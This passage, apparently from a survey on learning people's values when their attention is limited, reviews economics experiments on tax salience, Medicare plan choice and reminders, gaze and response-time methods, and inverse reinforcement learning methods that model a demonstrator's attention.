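An average attention weight of 0.35 could mean that every shopper gives the tax about a third of its proper weight, or that about a third of shoppers count the tax in full and the others ignore it. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones prove that researchers cannot distinguish these cases using total sales, so they ran an experiment that measured each person's response.

The experimenters asked 2,998 people in the 45 states with a sales tax to give the highest tag price they would pay for each of 20 household products. In the first round, one group faced no tax, another faced their city's usual tax, and a third faced triple that tax. In the second round, nobody faced a tax. Some participants received $20 to spend, and the experimenters carried out one of their decisions.

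The attention weight is the amount by which a tax lowers the highest tag price a shopper will accept, divided by the tax. Suppose a shopper would pay up to $10 for a product without tax. If the tax is 80 cents and they are fully attentive, they will accept a tag price of up to $9.20. If they will accept up to $9.80, the tax has lowered their limit by 20 cents, so their attention weight is 0.25.

That was also the average weight in the group with ordinary taxes, while the average in the triple-tax group was 0.48. Ignorance of the tax rate explains little of the neglect, since about half of participants knew their local rate exactly and the average guess was 7.05 percent, compared with a true average of 7.32 percent.

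The group without taxes was essential because its members offered 42 cents less for a product in the second round than in the first, although nothing about the tax had changed. Participants valued the average product at about $6, so this drift was almost as large as the ordinary tax. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones subtracted the drift from the other groups' results, assuming that it affected everyone equally.

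They also asked the two taxed groups whether they would have chosen higher tag prices in the first round if there had been no tax. The answers closely matched how people had behaved.

| Answer | Share of participants | Average attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 6% | About 1 |
| Maybe a little | 56% | About 0.5 |
| No | 38% | About 0 |

These differences mean that an observer can't safely use the average to correct one person's choices. Suppose the observer sees only that a shopper accepts a tag price of up to $9.20 when the tax is 80 cents. The product is worth $10 to the shopper if they count the tax and $9.20 if they ignore it. An observer who applies the average weight of 0.25 estimates $9.40, which is wrong in both cases.

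Differences in attention also affect who buys a product. If it costs $10 plus $1 of tax, someone who values it at $10.50 and ignores the tax will buy it, while someone who values it at $10.90 and notices the tax will not. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones estimate that such mismatches make the economic waste from an ordinary sales tax at least three times what it would be if everyone had the average attention weight.

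The benchmark in this experiment is a choice without tax, so it does not depend on reminding people to notice the tax. The three groups gave similar answers in the second round, which suggests that the first round had not anchored them. The triple-tax result is more open to the objection. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones acknowledge that people may overreact to a surprising tax, though people may also need time to adjust to it. But participants also gave the tax more weight on products they valued at over $5 than on ones they valued less, which suggests that higher stakes attract attention.

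If attention rises with the tax, comparing responses to small changes in tax and price will overstate attention, because shoppers count part of the tax increase and also notice more of the existing tax. If attention rises in a straight line from 0.25 at the ordinary tax to 0.48 at triple the tax, estimating the attention weight from a small increase in the ordinary tax would give about 0.37 instead of 0.25. The beer estimate could have this bias.

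### Insurance plans and known values

An observer who knows how people should weigh two attributes doesn't need a benchmark choice. For example, the holder of a Medicare drug plan pays a premium plus the share of drug bills that the plan doesn't cover. Apart from any difference in risk, a dollar of expected out-of-pocket cost should count as much as a dollar of premium.

Abaluck and Gruber (2011), in *Choice Inconsistencies among the Elderly*, used pharmacy records to calculate what each available plan would have cost each of 477,393 people in 2006. Only 12.2 percent of people chose the cheapest plan for the drugs they went on to use, and the average person could have saved 30.9 percent. People keeping last year's plan cannot explain these results, because 2006 was the programme's first year. Risk aversion doesn't explain them either, because the typical person could have saved 23.3 percent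 without taking on more risk.

In a logit model of the same choices, premiums had more than five times the weight of out-of-pocket costs. The standard plan left a range of spending, the "donut hole", uncovered, and people would also pay over $300 more for a plan that covered it than the coverage would save them. Abaluck and Gruber conclude that people respond to a plan's visible features but do not work out what those features mean for their own bills.

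Nobody knows what costs people expected when they chose. Using the costs they actually incurred instead makes the expectations look noisier than they were, which pushes the estimated weight on out-of-pocket costs towards zero. Abaluck and Gruber re-estimated the weights for about 15,000 people with a model that allows for private information, such as a recent diagnosis. This lowered the ratio of the two weights from 6.9 to 4.4, which is still far from 1.

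In *Choice Inconsistencies among the Elderly*, a comment with the same main title as the original, Ketcham, Kuminoff and Powers (2016) used Medicare's own records to challenge the conclusion. They found that 79 percent of decisions from 2006 to 2010 satisfied basic axioms of consumer theory. Under their test, a choice is a mistake only if some other plan was at least as good on every dimension considered, not just cost. By this standard, most people could have been choosing sensibly according to tastes that the original model left out.

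Abaluck and Gruber (2016) reply in *Choice Inconsistencies among the Elderly* that such a test can hardly detect mistakes. A person who pays thousands of dollars more for a plan with a very slightly better quality rating passes it. Even when the test compared only cost and risk among plans from the same brand, 38 percent of people in 2006 chose a plan that was worse on both, compared with 46 percent under random choice. The share fell to 23 percent by 2010.

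The two sides agree more closely on the weights than on what they mean.

| Estimate for 2006 | Weight on $100 of premium | Weight on $100 of out-of-pocket cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | −0.52 | −0.10 | 5.4 |
| Ketcham and colleagues, Medicare records | −0.56 | −0.10 | 5.5 |
| Abaluck and Gruber's reply, Medicare records | −0.79 | −0.17 | 4.7 |

Abaluck and Gruber concede that people paid some attention to their own needs when choosing donut-hole coverage. In the original data, people who spent little on drugs were about as likely to choose it as people who spent a lot, but in the complete records, heavier users chose it more often. Still, the coverage would have saved money for 14.6 percent of people, and only 22 percent of them chose it. The rest of that group missed savings that averaged $590.

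The remaining dispute is largely about how to treat the part of people's choices that the model can't explain. In one of Ketcham and colleagues' calculations, the estimated loss from poor choices is 27.8 percent of costs if that part reflects mistakes and 9.2 percent if it reflects real tastes. In the matching calculation in the reply, the figures are 19.8 and 16.5 percent. More records of the same kind would not settle this, because the observer has to decide which unexplained tastes to respect. The case for giving the two kinds of dollar equal weight is much stronger, and the large difference between their weights has survived the debate.

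People also did not seem to correct the mistake with practice. Abaluck and Gruber (2016), in *Evolving Choice Inconsistencies in Choice of Prescription Drug Insurance*, estimate that neither individuals nor successive groups of enrollees learned much over time.

These estimates come from ordinary enrolment decisions, so a prompt cannot have caused the distortion. When values are known, researchers can also check whether a prompt helps. Abaluck and Gruber describe a field experiment by Kling and colleagues in which people who received a comparison of plan costs based on their own prescriptions switched more often and ended up with lower costs. A letter about how quiet various flats were could also persuade more people to switch, but researchers would have no measure like plan costs to show whether those people had chosen better.

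### When prompts overshoot

In *Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference*, Conlon (2025) studied how prompts affect attention, using options whose attributes were all worth known amounts of money. The 590 online participants each made 80 choices between two options. Option A was a sum of money plus a lottery ticket. Option B was a collection of pennies, nickels and dimes plus three coloured boxes, each worth 0, 10 or 20 cents depending on its colour. One randomly picked choice determined each participant's bonus.

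The effect of ten cents on choices depended on where it appeared, though it should have been the same everywhere. Compared with ten cents in boxes, ten cents in coins had 2.1 times the effect, ten cents of guaranteed money had 2.8 times, and ten cents in the lottery had 0.3 times. The results were similar among the 74 percent of participants who could state the value of every coin and colour.

After 20 choices, most participants began to see a reminder about one attribute, such as "Remember, 12 pennies add $0.12!" The instructions explained that a computer had picked the attribute at random, and participants had to show that they understood this. The reminder still raised the weight on that attribute by 69 percent. It also lowered the weights on the other attributes by enough to offset about three quarters of the gain.

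The reminders also made people about 2 percentage points more likely to choose Option B, even though the average reminder was neither good nor bad news. This shouldn't have happened if people assumed an average value for attributes they overlooked. Conlon concludes that they left those attributes out, which is also how a low attention weight works.

Participants thought, on average, that the lottery gave them a 27 percent chance of winning, when the true chance was about 10 percent. Telling them the true odds still made them 5.1 points more likely to choose the option with the lottery, because the message reminded them that the lottery existed. A message that mentioned the lottery without its odds raised the figure by 9.1 points. An observer who ignored attention might conclude that people prefer worse odds.

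Conlon then estimated the value of boxes relative to coins from different sets of choices. The correct answer was 100 percent.

| Reminders that participants saw | Estimated value of boxes relative to coins |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| About a coin | 31% |
| About a box | 147% |
| Boxes measured with box reminders, coins with coin reminders | About 110% |

This directly supports the objection about prompting, since reminders about a box turned the bias against boxes into a bias in their favour. The supermarket's tags carried less of this risk because they showed the total price with tax instead of only reminding shoppers about the tax. The risk seems greater when someone teaching a robot gets a reminder to think about a particular feature.

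The method in the last row of the table, which Conlon calls "parallel active control-group experiments", offers a way around the problem. The observer measures the response to each of two attributes while people see a reminder about that attribute, and compares the two responses. The reminders can overshoot, as long as they do so equally for both attributes.

In the flats example, this could separate the Sunday viewer from the fully attentive neighbour, whose ordinary choices are identical. Suppose a reminder raises both people's attention to the attribute it mentions to 1.2. The Sunday viewer's true weights are 1 on rent and 1 on quiet, so the decision weight on each is 1.2 when a reminder mentions it. The ratio of quiet to rent is 1, which makes flat B better for the viewer. The neighbour's true weights are 1 on rent and ½ on quiet, so the corresponding decision weights are 1.2 and 0.6.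 The ratio is ½, which makes flat A better for the neighbour.

The method works only if the two reminders produce equal attention. They roughly did for coins and boxes, although the remaining error was close to statistically significant among participants who knew all the values. Conlon could test this condition only because the true values were known. If a recording of traffic raised attention to quiet to 1.8 while a note about rent raised attention to rent to only 1.2, the method would overstate the value of quiet by half, and it would be impossible to detect the error from the choices.

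A reminder's effect lasted after the reminder disappeared from the screen, but ended once a reminder about another attribute replaced it. An observer should therefore record choices while people can still see the reminder.

### Where people look

An eye tracker can measure attention without a prompt. The best-known model connecting gaze to choice is the attentional drift-diffusion model, which Krajbich, Armel and Rangel introduced in 2010 in *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*. In this model, a person choosing between A and B builds up evidence from moment to moment. The running total starts at zero and moves partly at random. The person takes A if the total reaches an upper limit and B if it reaches a lower one.

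The average movement depends on where the person is looking. It is proportional to

V_A − βV_B while they look at A, and

βV_A − V_B while they look at B.

The number β is the share of an option's value that remains while the person looks at the other option. At β = 1, gaze makes no difference. Krajbich and colleagues estimated β at about 0.3 for choices between snacks. In a later study of purchases, where people looked back and forth between a product and its price, the estimate was about 0.7. An observer therefore can't measure β in one task and assume it holds in another.

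Suppose flats A and B are worth 3 and 4 to someone with a β of 0.3. The total moves towards A at a rate of 3 − 1.2 = 1.8 while they look at A, and towards B at a rate of 4 − 0.9 = 3.1 while they look at B. If they look at each flat half the time, the total drifts towards B, the better flat, but it drifts towards A if they look at A more than about 63 percent of the time.

Equal looking time is the anchor in this model because the average movement is then ½(1 + β)(V_A − V_B), which always has the same sign as the true difference in value. An observer could select occasions when the person looked at both options for the same amount of time, or estimate β and correct for unequal looking times on other occasions.

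The same idea can apply when a person underweights an attribute, as the Sunday viewer does, rather than a whole flat. Suppose each attribute keeps 0.3 of its weight while the person is looking at the other one. If they spend 19 percent of their time on information about quiet and the rest on rent, quiet has an attention weight of 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.19 = 0.43, and rent has 0.87. Attention has halved the weight on quiet relative to rent, so the observer should double the relative weight inferred from the person's choices.

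But the neighbour might also spend only 19 percent of the time looking at information about quiet because they care less about it. Doubling their weight on quiet would then introduce an error. The correction is valid only if gaze affects choice and doesn't simply reflect what people already want.

There is good evidence that how long people look at an option can affect whether they choose it. In *Gaze bias both reflects and influences preference*, Shimojo and colleagues reported in 2003 that people were more likely to prefer a face that the experimenters had shown them for longer. In 2008, Armel, Beaumel and Rangel found that displaying foods for longer made people more likely to choose the ones they liked and less likely to choose the ones they disliked. The model predicts both results because it assumes that looking at an option magnifies its value, whether positive or negative.

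Some evidence also suggests that gaze follows what people want. When participants in a 2020 experiment by Sepulveda and colleagues had to pick the snack they liked less, they tended to look longer at the snack they were about to pick. If looking at a snack simply made people like it more, they should have looked longer at the snack they preferred, whichever snack they were asked to pick. Other experiments have found that valuable options attract people's gaze even when they are irrelevant to the decision.

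Both effects are probably real. Natural gaze requires no prompt, but it partly reflects the preferences the observer is trying to measure. If the experimenter controls how long people see each option, preferences can't determine the viewing time, but the display then works like one of Conlon's reminders. Showing both options for equal times is the best safeguard, though it assumes that equal viewing produces equal attention.

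Conlon points out that people can also attend to something without looking at it, such as a voice in the next room. An eye tracker would record how long the Sunday viewer looked at a floor plan, but not whether they were listening for traffic.

### How long people take

When choices are noisy, the option a person usually picks may not be the one they value more on average. People usually decide faster when one option seems much better than the other, and *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) shows how to use response times to recover preferences.

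Suppose a renter's feelings about two flats, A and B, vary from day to day. On 73 days out of 100, A seems better by 1 unit, and on the other 27, B seems better by 5. The renter picks A 73 percent of the time, but B is better on average by 0.62 units. The logit model excludes this case by assuming that the noise has a particular shape. An observer could not tell from choices between these two flats alone that the assumption was wrong.

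Response times can reveal it, because the renter would pick B quickly and A slowly. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that A has the higher average value if, within any time t, the person chooses A at least as often as B. The condition fails for this renter because the early choices are all for B.

The proof is short. Let D be the difference in value between A and B on a given occasion, including the noise. Its average is

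∫₀^∞ [P(D > z) − P(D < −z)] dz.

If larger differences always lead to faster decisions, the person has chosen A by time t if and only if D is above some number z, and has chosen B by then if and only if D is below −z. The condition therefore means the bracket is never negative, so the average can't be negative either. The result needs no assumption about the shape of the noise, but it needs decision time to depend only on the size of the difference.

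If the observer also assumes that the noise is symmetric, response times can help rank options that the person never compared directly. For example, if someone usually chooses both A and B over C but chooses A faster, that suggests they value A more than B. This inference requires the link between value and speed to be the same in both comparisons. Shubatt and Yang's work on complexity gives some reason to doubt that, because A may be easier to compare with C than B is.

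The method has a more basic limit when attention distorts choices. Given enough time, the person always makes a choice, so the condition can never hold in favour of an option that they choose less than half the time. The Sunday viewer chooses flat A 73 percent of the time, so response times could at most confirm that A is better.

The viewer and the neighbour both act as if A were better by 1 unit, so on this account, with logit noise, they would choose A equally often and equally fast. An analyst can use response times to correct a wrong assumption about noise, but not a wrong weight that affects both the choice and its speed.

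Response times also cannot show whether a prompt has made people give something too much weight. If a reminder about traffic led the viewer to give quiet twice its proper weight, the viewer would choose B more often and more quickly, and the response times would support the new ranking as well as they supported the old one. Timing people does not itself prompt them, but the observer must avoid hurrying them. In Bondi and colleagues' experiment with work contracts, a bonus for fast answers changed how people weighed pay against work.

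## Reward learning that models the demonstrator's attention

Robots and driving systems often learn from demonstrations, in which a person carries out a whole task and a machine infers the reward from the sequence of actions. Most inverse reinforcement learning methods assume that the demonstrator sees everything relevant and acts optimally, apart from some noise in certain methods. A demonstrator who overlooks a patch of ice or forgets about a laptop on the table violates this assumption. Researchers first studied how much this harms reward inference, and some have since built methods that estimate the demonstrator's attention.

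### What a wrong model of the demonstrator costs

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives a simple example. A shopper who can't judge a cheaper product on its merits buys one in flashy packaging. A robot that doesn't realize this infers that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the most extreme cases, the person's choice is the worst of the options the robot thinks they had, so the robot infers the opposite of their real preferences.

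Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which wrong models still lead to the right reward when data are unlimited. A model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no error. If the observer only needs to know the best policy, the logit model works for any demonstrator who takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best ones most often. The Sunday viewer doesn't meet even this condition, because they usually take flat A, which is the worse flat. If the observer needs the full ranking of policies, the only error the logit model tolerates is a wrong noise level.

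None of the standard models is robust to mistakes about the outcomes the demonstrator expects from each action. An observer makes such a mistake whenever the demonstrator overlooks part of the scene.

That paper counted an inferred reward as wrong if its best policies differed even slightly from those of the true reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measured the size of the error on a scale from 0 to 1. Two rewards are at distance 0 if they rank all policies identically, and at distance 1 if their rankings are reversed. If the observer is even slightly wrong about the demonstrator's expectations, the error cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5.

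The earlier example of outcomes worth 1,001 and −999 shows how a small mistake can matter a lot. If the person believes the odds are even when they are really 51 to 49, an observer who assumes the person knows the real odds may value the action at 1 instead of 21.

Skalse and Abate also proved that no continuous model of behaviour, including logit, guarantees an accurate reward if the observed behaviour is slightly off. Suppose one renter slightly prefers quiet streets and another slightly prefers busy ones. Both choose almost at random, so a small error could lead an observer to confuse them, and the distance measure treats their rewards as opposites because it ignores the strength of preferences. This makes the theorem less alarming, since bad advice would leave either renter only slightly worse off.

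Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, were more optimistic. They too found a case in which a tiny error in the model causes a huge error in the reward, but the proof invents a demonstrator whose bias affects exactly the actions that the observer happened to record. They then proved a guarantee for better-behaved cases:

average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × D.

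D is the average difference between the assumed and real behaviour over the states the demonstrator visits. The constant c measures how sharply the probability of an action responds to changes in the reward parameters. The guarantee requires a condition called strong log-concavity, which roughly means that a person who already prefers an option never turns away from it when it becomes more rewarding. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task in which the condition fails.

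The guarantee can be weak for a demonstrator with false expectations. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the formula allows D to reach 800 times the error in the demonstrator's expectations.

The errors in their experiments were milder. In three small grid worlds, simulated demonstrators underestimated how often they would slip in the wrong direction, and the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with D. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The observer had to infer where the pad was, and its estimate improved steadily as the researchers replaced a near-optimal model of the player with one based on the recordings.

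But the researchers knew where the pad was, so they could check that each change to the model was an improvement. An observer who doesn't know the reward usually can't check this.

The two groups disagree partly because they measure error differently. Skalse and Abate object that two rewards can be far apart in squared distance yet rank every policy identically, as a reward and a large multiple of it do, or be very close yet rank policies in reverse. They also point out that Hong and colleagues assume the data identify a single reward. But Skalse and Abate's own negative results depend on allowing rewards as extreme as 1,001 and −999. They concede that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of these results, if the true reward is still allowed.

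In the example of the flats, where the reward is a weighted sum of two attributes, mild inattention distorts the estimated weights only slightly. If quiet gets 95 percent of the attention that rent gets, an observer who doesn't model attention estimates the weight on quiet as 0.95 instead of 1. The observer recommends the wrong flat only if quiet gets less than 75 percent of the attention that rent gets. So modelling attention is most useful when people largely or entirely overlook an attribute.

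### When a bias makes behaviour more informative

A bias does less harm if the observer knows about it, and it can even help. Suppose an observer knows that a renter's true weight on rent is 1 and their true weight on quiet is between 1 and 2. A fully attentive renter who chooses without noise takes flat B whatever their exact weight on quiet, so the choice doesn't narrow the range. A renter who halves the weight on quiet takes B only if the true weight is above 1.5, so an observer who knows about the halving can rule out half the range after one choice.

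In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found this effect in simulations. In one, an observer tries to infer how much a driver who has to merge into traffic cares about speed. A driver who plans far ahead merges between two cars whether or not they care about speed. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed starts to overtake by going off the road, while one who cares less merges.

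The driver's reward was equally likely to be any of four. The observer learned almost nothing about it from watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead, but watching one who planned three steps ahead was about as informative as ruling out two of the four rewards. In small random environments, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality that Chan and colleagues simulated were more informative than perfect rationality, at least at some strength.

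These gains require the observer to have the right model of the person. When the observer treated a biased person as merely noisy, the inferred reward could be worse than a guess based only on the observer's prior beliefs. For example, if the renter who halves the weight on quiet has a true weight of 1.2, they choose as if it were 0.6 and take flat A. An observer who assumes full attention then wrongly concludes that the weight is below 0.75.

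In many of the simulations, an observer who knew the type of bias but had its strength wrong still did much better than one who assumed only random errors. This is encouraging for modeling attention, because it may be easier to learn that a person neglects noise at viewings than to learn how much they neglect it. All the demonstrators were simulated, so the researchers knew which bias each one had.

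### Inferring what a driver left out

In 2022, Ho and colleagues proposed value-guided construal, a theory of how people simplify a problem before they plan. A construal is a picture of a situation that includes only some of its objects. The person plans as if the other objects didn't exist, then acts in the real world, where those objects can still get in the way. For example, someone overtaking on a highway needs to think about the car in front and the car in the passing lane, but can safely leave out a car parked at the roadside.

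Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, added habits of attention to this theory and then ran it in reverse, to infer a driver's habits from their driving. In their model, the value of a picture C is

VOR(C) = V(C) − |C|,

where V(C) is the average reward the driver will really earn by following a plan based on C, and |C| is the number of objects in the picture. The probability that the driver uses picture C is proportional to

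exp(VOR(C) + λ_ice n_ice(C) + λ_cone n_cone(C) + λ_parked n_parked(C)).

Here n_ice(C) is the number of ice patches in the picture, and the other counts are the numbers of traffic cones and parked cars. A negative λ_ice represents a habit of ignoring ice, which someone might acquire by driving mostly in southern California.

The first tests used a small grid world. The driver earns 100 for reaching the goal, loses 10 for hitting a cone, and loses 100 for hitting a parked car, which also ends the trip. On ice, the car slips sideways with probability 0.4.

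Suppose an ice patch lies between two cones that the driver has already noticed. Ignoring the penalty for a detour, noticing the ice avoids an average loss of 0.4 × 10 = 4 and adds a penalty of 1 for the extra object. A driver with no habits has odds of e³, or about 20 to 1, of noticing it. With λ_ice = −10, the exponent becomes 4 − 1 − 10 = −7, and the odds are about 1,100 to 1 against noticing it.

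If the patch lies between two parked cars instead, slipping reduces the driver's reward by 200, because they incur the penalty and lose the reward for arriving. Noticing the ice now saves 80, so the exponent is 80 − 1 − 10 = 69 and the same driver practically always notices. They would drive over this patch too only if the habit were much stronger, such as λ_ice = −100.

An observer can't see the driver's picture, so the method adds up the possibilities. The likelihood of a trip ζ, given habits λ, is

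P(ζ | λ) = Σ_C P(C | λ) Π_t π_C(a_t | s_t).

The term π_C(a_t | s_t) is the probability that a driver who plans with picture C takes action a_t in state s_t. Multiplying these probabilities over every step gives the probability of the trip under that picture. The sum weights each picture by how likely the driver is to use it. The observer looks for the habits that make all of the driver's trips together most likely.

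Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers, with each λ drawn at random between −50 and 50. Every driver made 125 trips, five in each of 25 layouts. The method recovered the habits for ice and cones well, but did badly with parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that drivers noticed the parked cars that mattered whatever their habits, so very different values of λ_parked produced nearly the same driving. An observer could still predict these drivers' behavior on similar roads, but not where crashes mattered less.

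They also tested whether standard IRL could reproduce inattentive driving by treating it as a preference for ice. They generated 100 trips by a simulated driver with λ_ice = −10. They gave the IRL model the real rewards and let it fit a bonus for driving on ice, another for ice between cones, the amount of noise, and the discount factor. The simulated driver had crossed two ice patches about equally often, but the best-fitting IRL model crossed one and largely avoided the other. It also behaved more erratically and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

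A reward with a separate bonus for each patch might have fitted better, since a reward tailored to behaviour can explain a great deal of it. But such a reward would imply that the driver likes particular patches of ice, and it would be no help on a new road.

For a more realistic test, Banerjee and colleagues used ten traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. They simulated 215 drivers who each attended to one other vehicle at a time. The drivers' habits of attention concerned that vehicle's position, its heading and whether it was coming closer. The method recovered these habits reliably from 80 nine-second clips per driver, or about 12 minutes of driving. Only the scenes and the movements of the other vehicles were real. A trained program drove the car, and its choice of what to attend to came from the same model that the method then fitted. The model also assumed that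 a driver's picture of the scene stays the same for the whole trip, so it can't yet represent someone who suddenly notices a cyclist.

The method has not yet been tried on human drivers, and in every test it was given the reward. It needs the reward to identify attention. An observer who knows the true weights can divide the decision weights by them to find attention, but here the observer is trying to find the true weights. Given the wrong reward, the method would also get attention wrong. For example, a driver who sees the ice but doesn't mind hitting a cone might drive over the ice, and the method would infer that the driver tends to ignore ice.

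### Inferring the goal and the picture together

Two years earlier, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, had tried to infer the reward and the mental picture at the same time. They apply Bayes' rule to both:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃).

R is the reward, and T̃ is the person's simplified view of what each action leads to. Standard IRL assumes T̃ is accurate and infers only R.

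In their example, Alice wants coffee and much prefers a bakery to a fast food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only by cutting through an unlocked building. She doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the fast food restaurant. An observer who overlooks her ignorance concludes that she prefers the restaurant.

They turned the story into three grids, each with a pink goal, a yellow goal and some large blocks. Parts of the blocks, called notches, are a lighter blue, and people can walk through them. Some people don't notice this and treat every block as solid. In one grid, a person can reach the pink goal without using a notch.

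| Person | Grid where pink is reachable without notches | Two grids where pink is reachable only through notches |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers pink, notices notches | Pink | Pink |
| Prefers pink, overlooks notches | Pink | Yellow |
| Prefers yellow, notices notches | Yellow | Yellow |
| Prefers yellow, overlooks notches | Yellow | Yellow |

Someone who prefers pink but overlooks the notches goes to yellow twice and to pink once. Standard IRL concluded with confidence that this person preferred yellow. The joint method correctly inferred that they preferred pink. (It can also tell the two people who prefer yellow apart, because the one who notices the notches uses them as shortcuts.)

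Rane and colleagues showed the same routes to 100 people. In the hard case, 70 percent correctly answered that the person preferred pink, while 98 or 99 percent answered correctly in each of the other three cases. The joint method's answers correlated with the human answers at 0.97, compared with 0.76 for standard IRL, but each correlation is based on only four cases. The participants also had some help, because the instructions said that notches were easy to miss and that everyone would go to their preferred goal if they thought they could reach it.

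The grid with the accessible pink goal separates preference from attention because, in that grid, overlooking the notches doesn't change which goal the person can reach. Without it, someone who prefers pink but overlooks the notches would behave just like someone who prefers yellow and overlooks them, so the inferred preference would depend entirely on the prior, P(R, T̃).

The result also depends on a short list of explanations that the researchers wrote by hand. A person who sees the notches but hates squeezing through them would go to pink when the way was open and to yellow otherwise, just like a person who prefers pink and overlooks the notches. A robot that pointed out the notches would help the second person and annoy the first. Rane and colleagues' method leaves out the dislike of notches, so this confusion can't arise in their experiment, but outside the grids somebody has to decide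 which such explanations to include.

The same approach could help with a renter who never reached the second page of listings, if the observer had also seen them choose from listings that fit on a single page. It would not help with the Sunday viewer unless the observer knew of an occasion when the viewer gave quiet its proper weight.

### Asking the teacher about neglected features

Merker and colleagues try to create such an occasion. In their example, a person guides a robot arm to teach it to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the arm passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy with the cup to think about it.

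Their model gives every feature its own attention weight. The probability that the teacher demonstrates path τ is proportional to

exp(Σ_k a_k θ_k φ_k(τ)),

where φ_k(τ) is the total amount of feature k along the path. This is the logit model with attention applied to whole paths, so demonstrations under constant attention reveal only the products a_k θ_k. Merker and colleagues get further by asking for a second set of demonstrations under different attention.

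They start by removing features that probably don't matter. A language model, GPT-5.2, reads a description of the task and judges whether a typical person would consider each feature necessary. It might keep the laptop and drop a fork.

The method then measures how much each remaining feature varies across the demonstrations. If a teacher is careful about the distance to the laptop, that distance should be similar every time. The amount of variation that counts as high depends on the feature, so the method compares each feature's variation with that in demonstrations from simulated teachers who either pursue the feature or ignore it. It then picks the set of neglected features that best explains the pattern. High variation shows only that the product a_k θ_k is small, so the method relies on the language model for the assumption that the feature matters.

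Next, the robot names the feature to the teacher, with a message such as "I am uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it. Finally, the method fits one set of true weights to both sets of demonstrations, but with different attention weights for each:

| | Named feature | Other features |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstrations | Low attention | High attention |
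| New demonstrations | High attention | Low attention |

The researchers used simulated teachers to choose the numbers for "low" and "high", which serve as the anchor. The method learns about the laptop mostly from the new demonstrations and about everything else mostly from the first ones. This assumes that "high" means the same in both sets.

If a prompt draws more attention to the feature it names than the teacher gives other features unprompted, the method will overvalue the named feature. Suppose the laptop and an upright cup both have a true weight of 1, and the teacher gave the cup an attention weight of 1 unprompted. If the prompt raises the laptop's attention weight to 1.5, the robot will learn a weight of 1.5 for it. Conlon found the same overshoot when only one attribute had a reminder. The remedy there was to measure each attribute under its own reminder, which would require the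 robot to ask about every feature, including those the teacher already handles well.

In simulations, a teacher gave ten demonstrations while ignoring one or two of four features: the distances to the laptop and to a person, the height above the table, and the tilt of the cup. The robot then asked for up to five more. Asking about the features the method had picked generally led to a better reward than asking about random ones, and to almost as good a reward as asking about the features the teacher had actually ignored. The advantage largely held when the researchers added an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker as distractions. But when the teacher had ignored the height above the table, the robot did well from the start, because paths that were good in other ways also tended to stay low. The simulated teachers followed the method's model of attention and gave full attention to whatever the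 robot asked about.

Merker and colleagues then ran a study in which 12 people taught a real robot arm. Each person gave demonstrations under three conditions: the robot only asked for a demonstration, first showed how it would currently do the task, or named the neglected feature. The researchers combined the new demonstrations with a fixed set of earlier ones and measured how much the quality of the learned behaviour changed, as a fraction of the range between the best and worst test paths.

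| What the robot did first | Separate attention weights in the analysis | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|
| Named the feature | Yes | +0.021 |
| Named the feature | No | −0.017 |
| Showed its current behaviour | No | −0.016 |
| Nothing | No | −0.018 |

The main comparison, +0.021 against −0.016 and −0.018, is statistically significant, but the conditions differ in both the request and the analysis. Without separate attention weights, naming the feature did no better than the alternatives. When all three conditions used separate weights, the differences between them were no longer significant. Most of the measured gain therefore came from the analysis. Merker and colleagues reply that only an explanation justifies that analysis, because otherwise nobody knows what the teacher was attending to. Participants' reports support this. People who heard the feature's name overwhelmingly said they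 had emphasized it, while those who watched the robot often misjudged which feature was the problem.

The study did not test the whole method. The robot always named the right feature, so the experiment could not show whether the variation in real people's demonstrations reveals what they neglected. The researchers also told participants beforehand that all four features mattered, and scored the results as if they mattered equally, so the experimenters, not the participants, set the weights treated as true. Participants therefore could not express real indifference to the laptop, which the second set of demonstrations should distinguish from neglect. Naming the feature did not measurably reduce participants' workload. Five participants preferred it, five preferred to see the robot's behaviour, and two preferred neither.

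The demonstrations also showed that a prompt can direct attention without making clear what the teacher should do. When the robot asked about the distance to a person, participants varied more in how far away they kept the arm, with a standard deviation of 0.099 compared with 0.022 when it gave no guidance, though average distances hardly changed. In the laptop task, some participants took the request to mean they should show a safe working distance and moved closer than before, while others kept as far away as they could. Merker and colleagues suggest adding a picture of the intended behaviour, but a picture of how far to stay from the laptop would give the teacher the answer the robot is supposed to learn from them.

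## Learning values from ratings, surveys and clicks

Companies that train chatbots or rank social media posts learn from the ratings and clicks of strangers. They usually have to guess what had those people's attention, whereas a robot with one teacher can ask about a feature the teacher seems to have neglected.

### How a reward model learns from ratings

To collect ratings, a developer shows people two answers to the same question and records which one they prefer. The developer then trains a reward model, a neural network that gives each answer a score. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard assumption that people choose between the answers as in the logit model with two options, with the scores as the values. Machine-learning researchers call this the Bradley-Terry model. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as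 probable as possible. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly.

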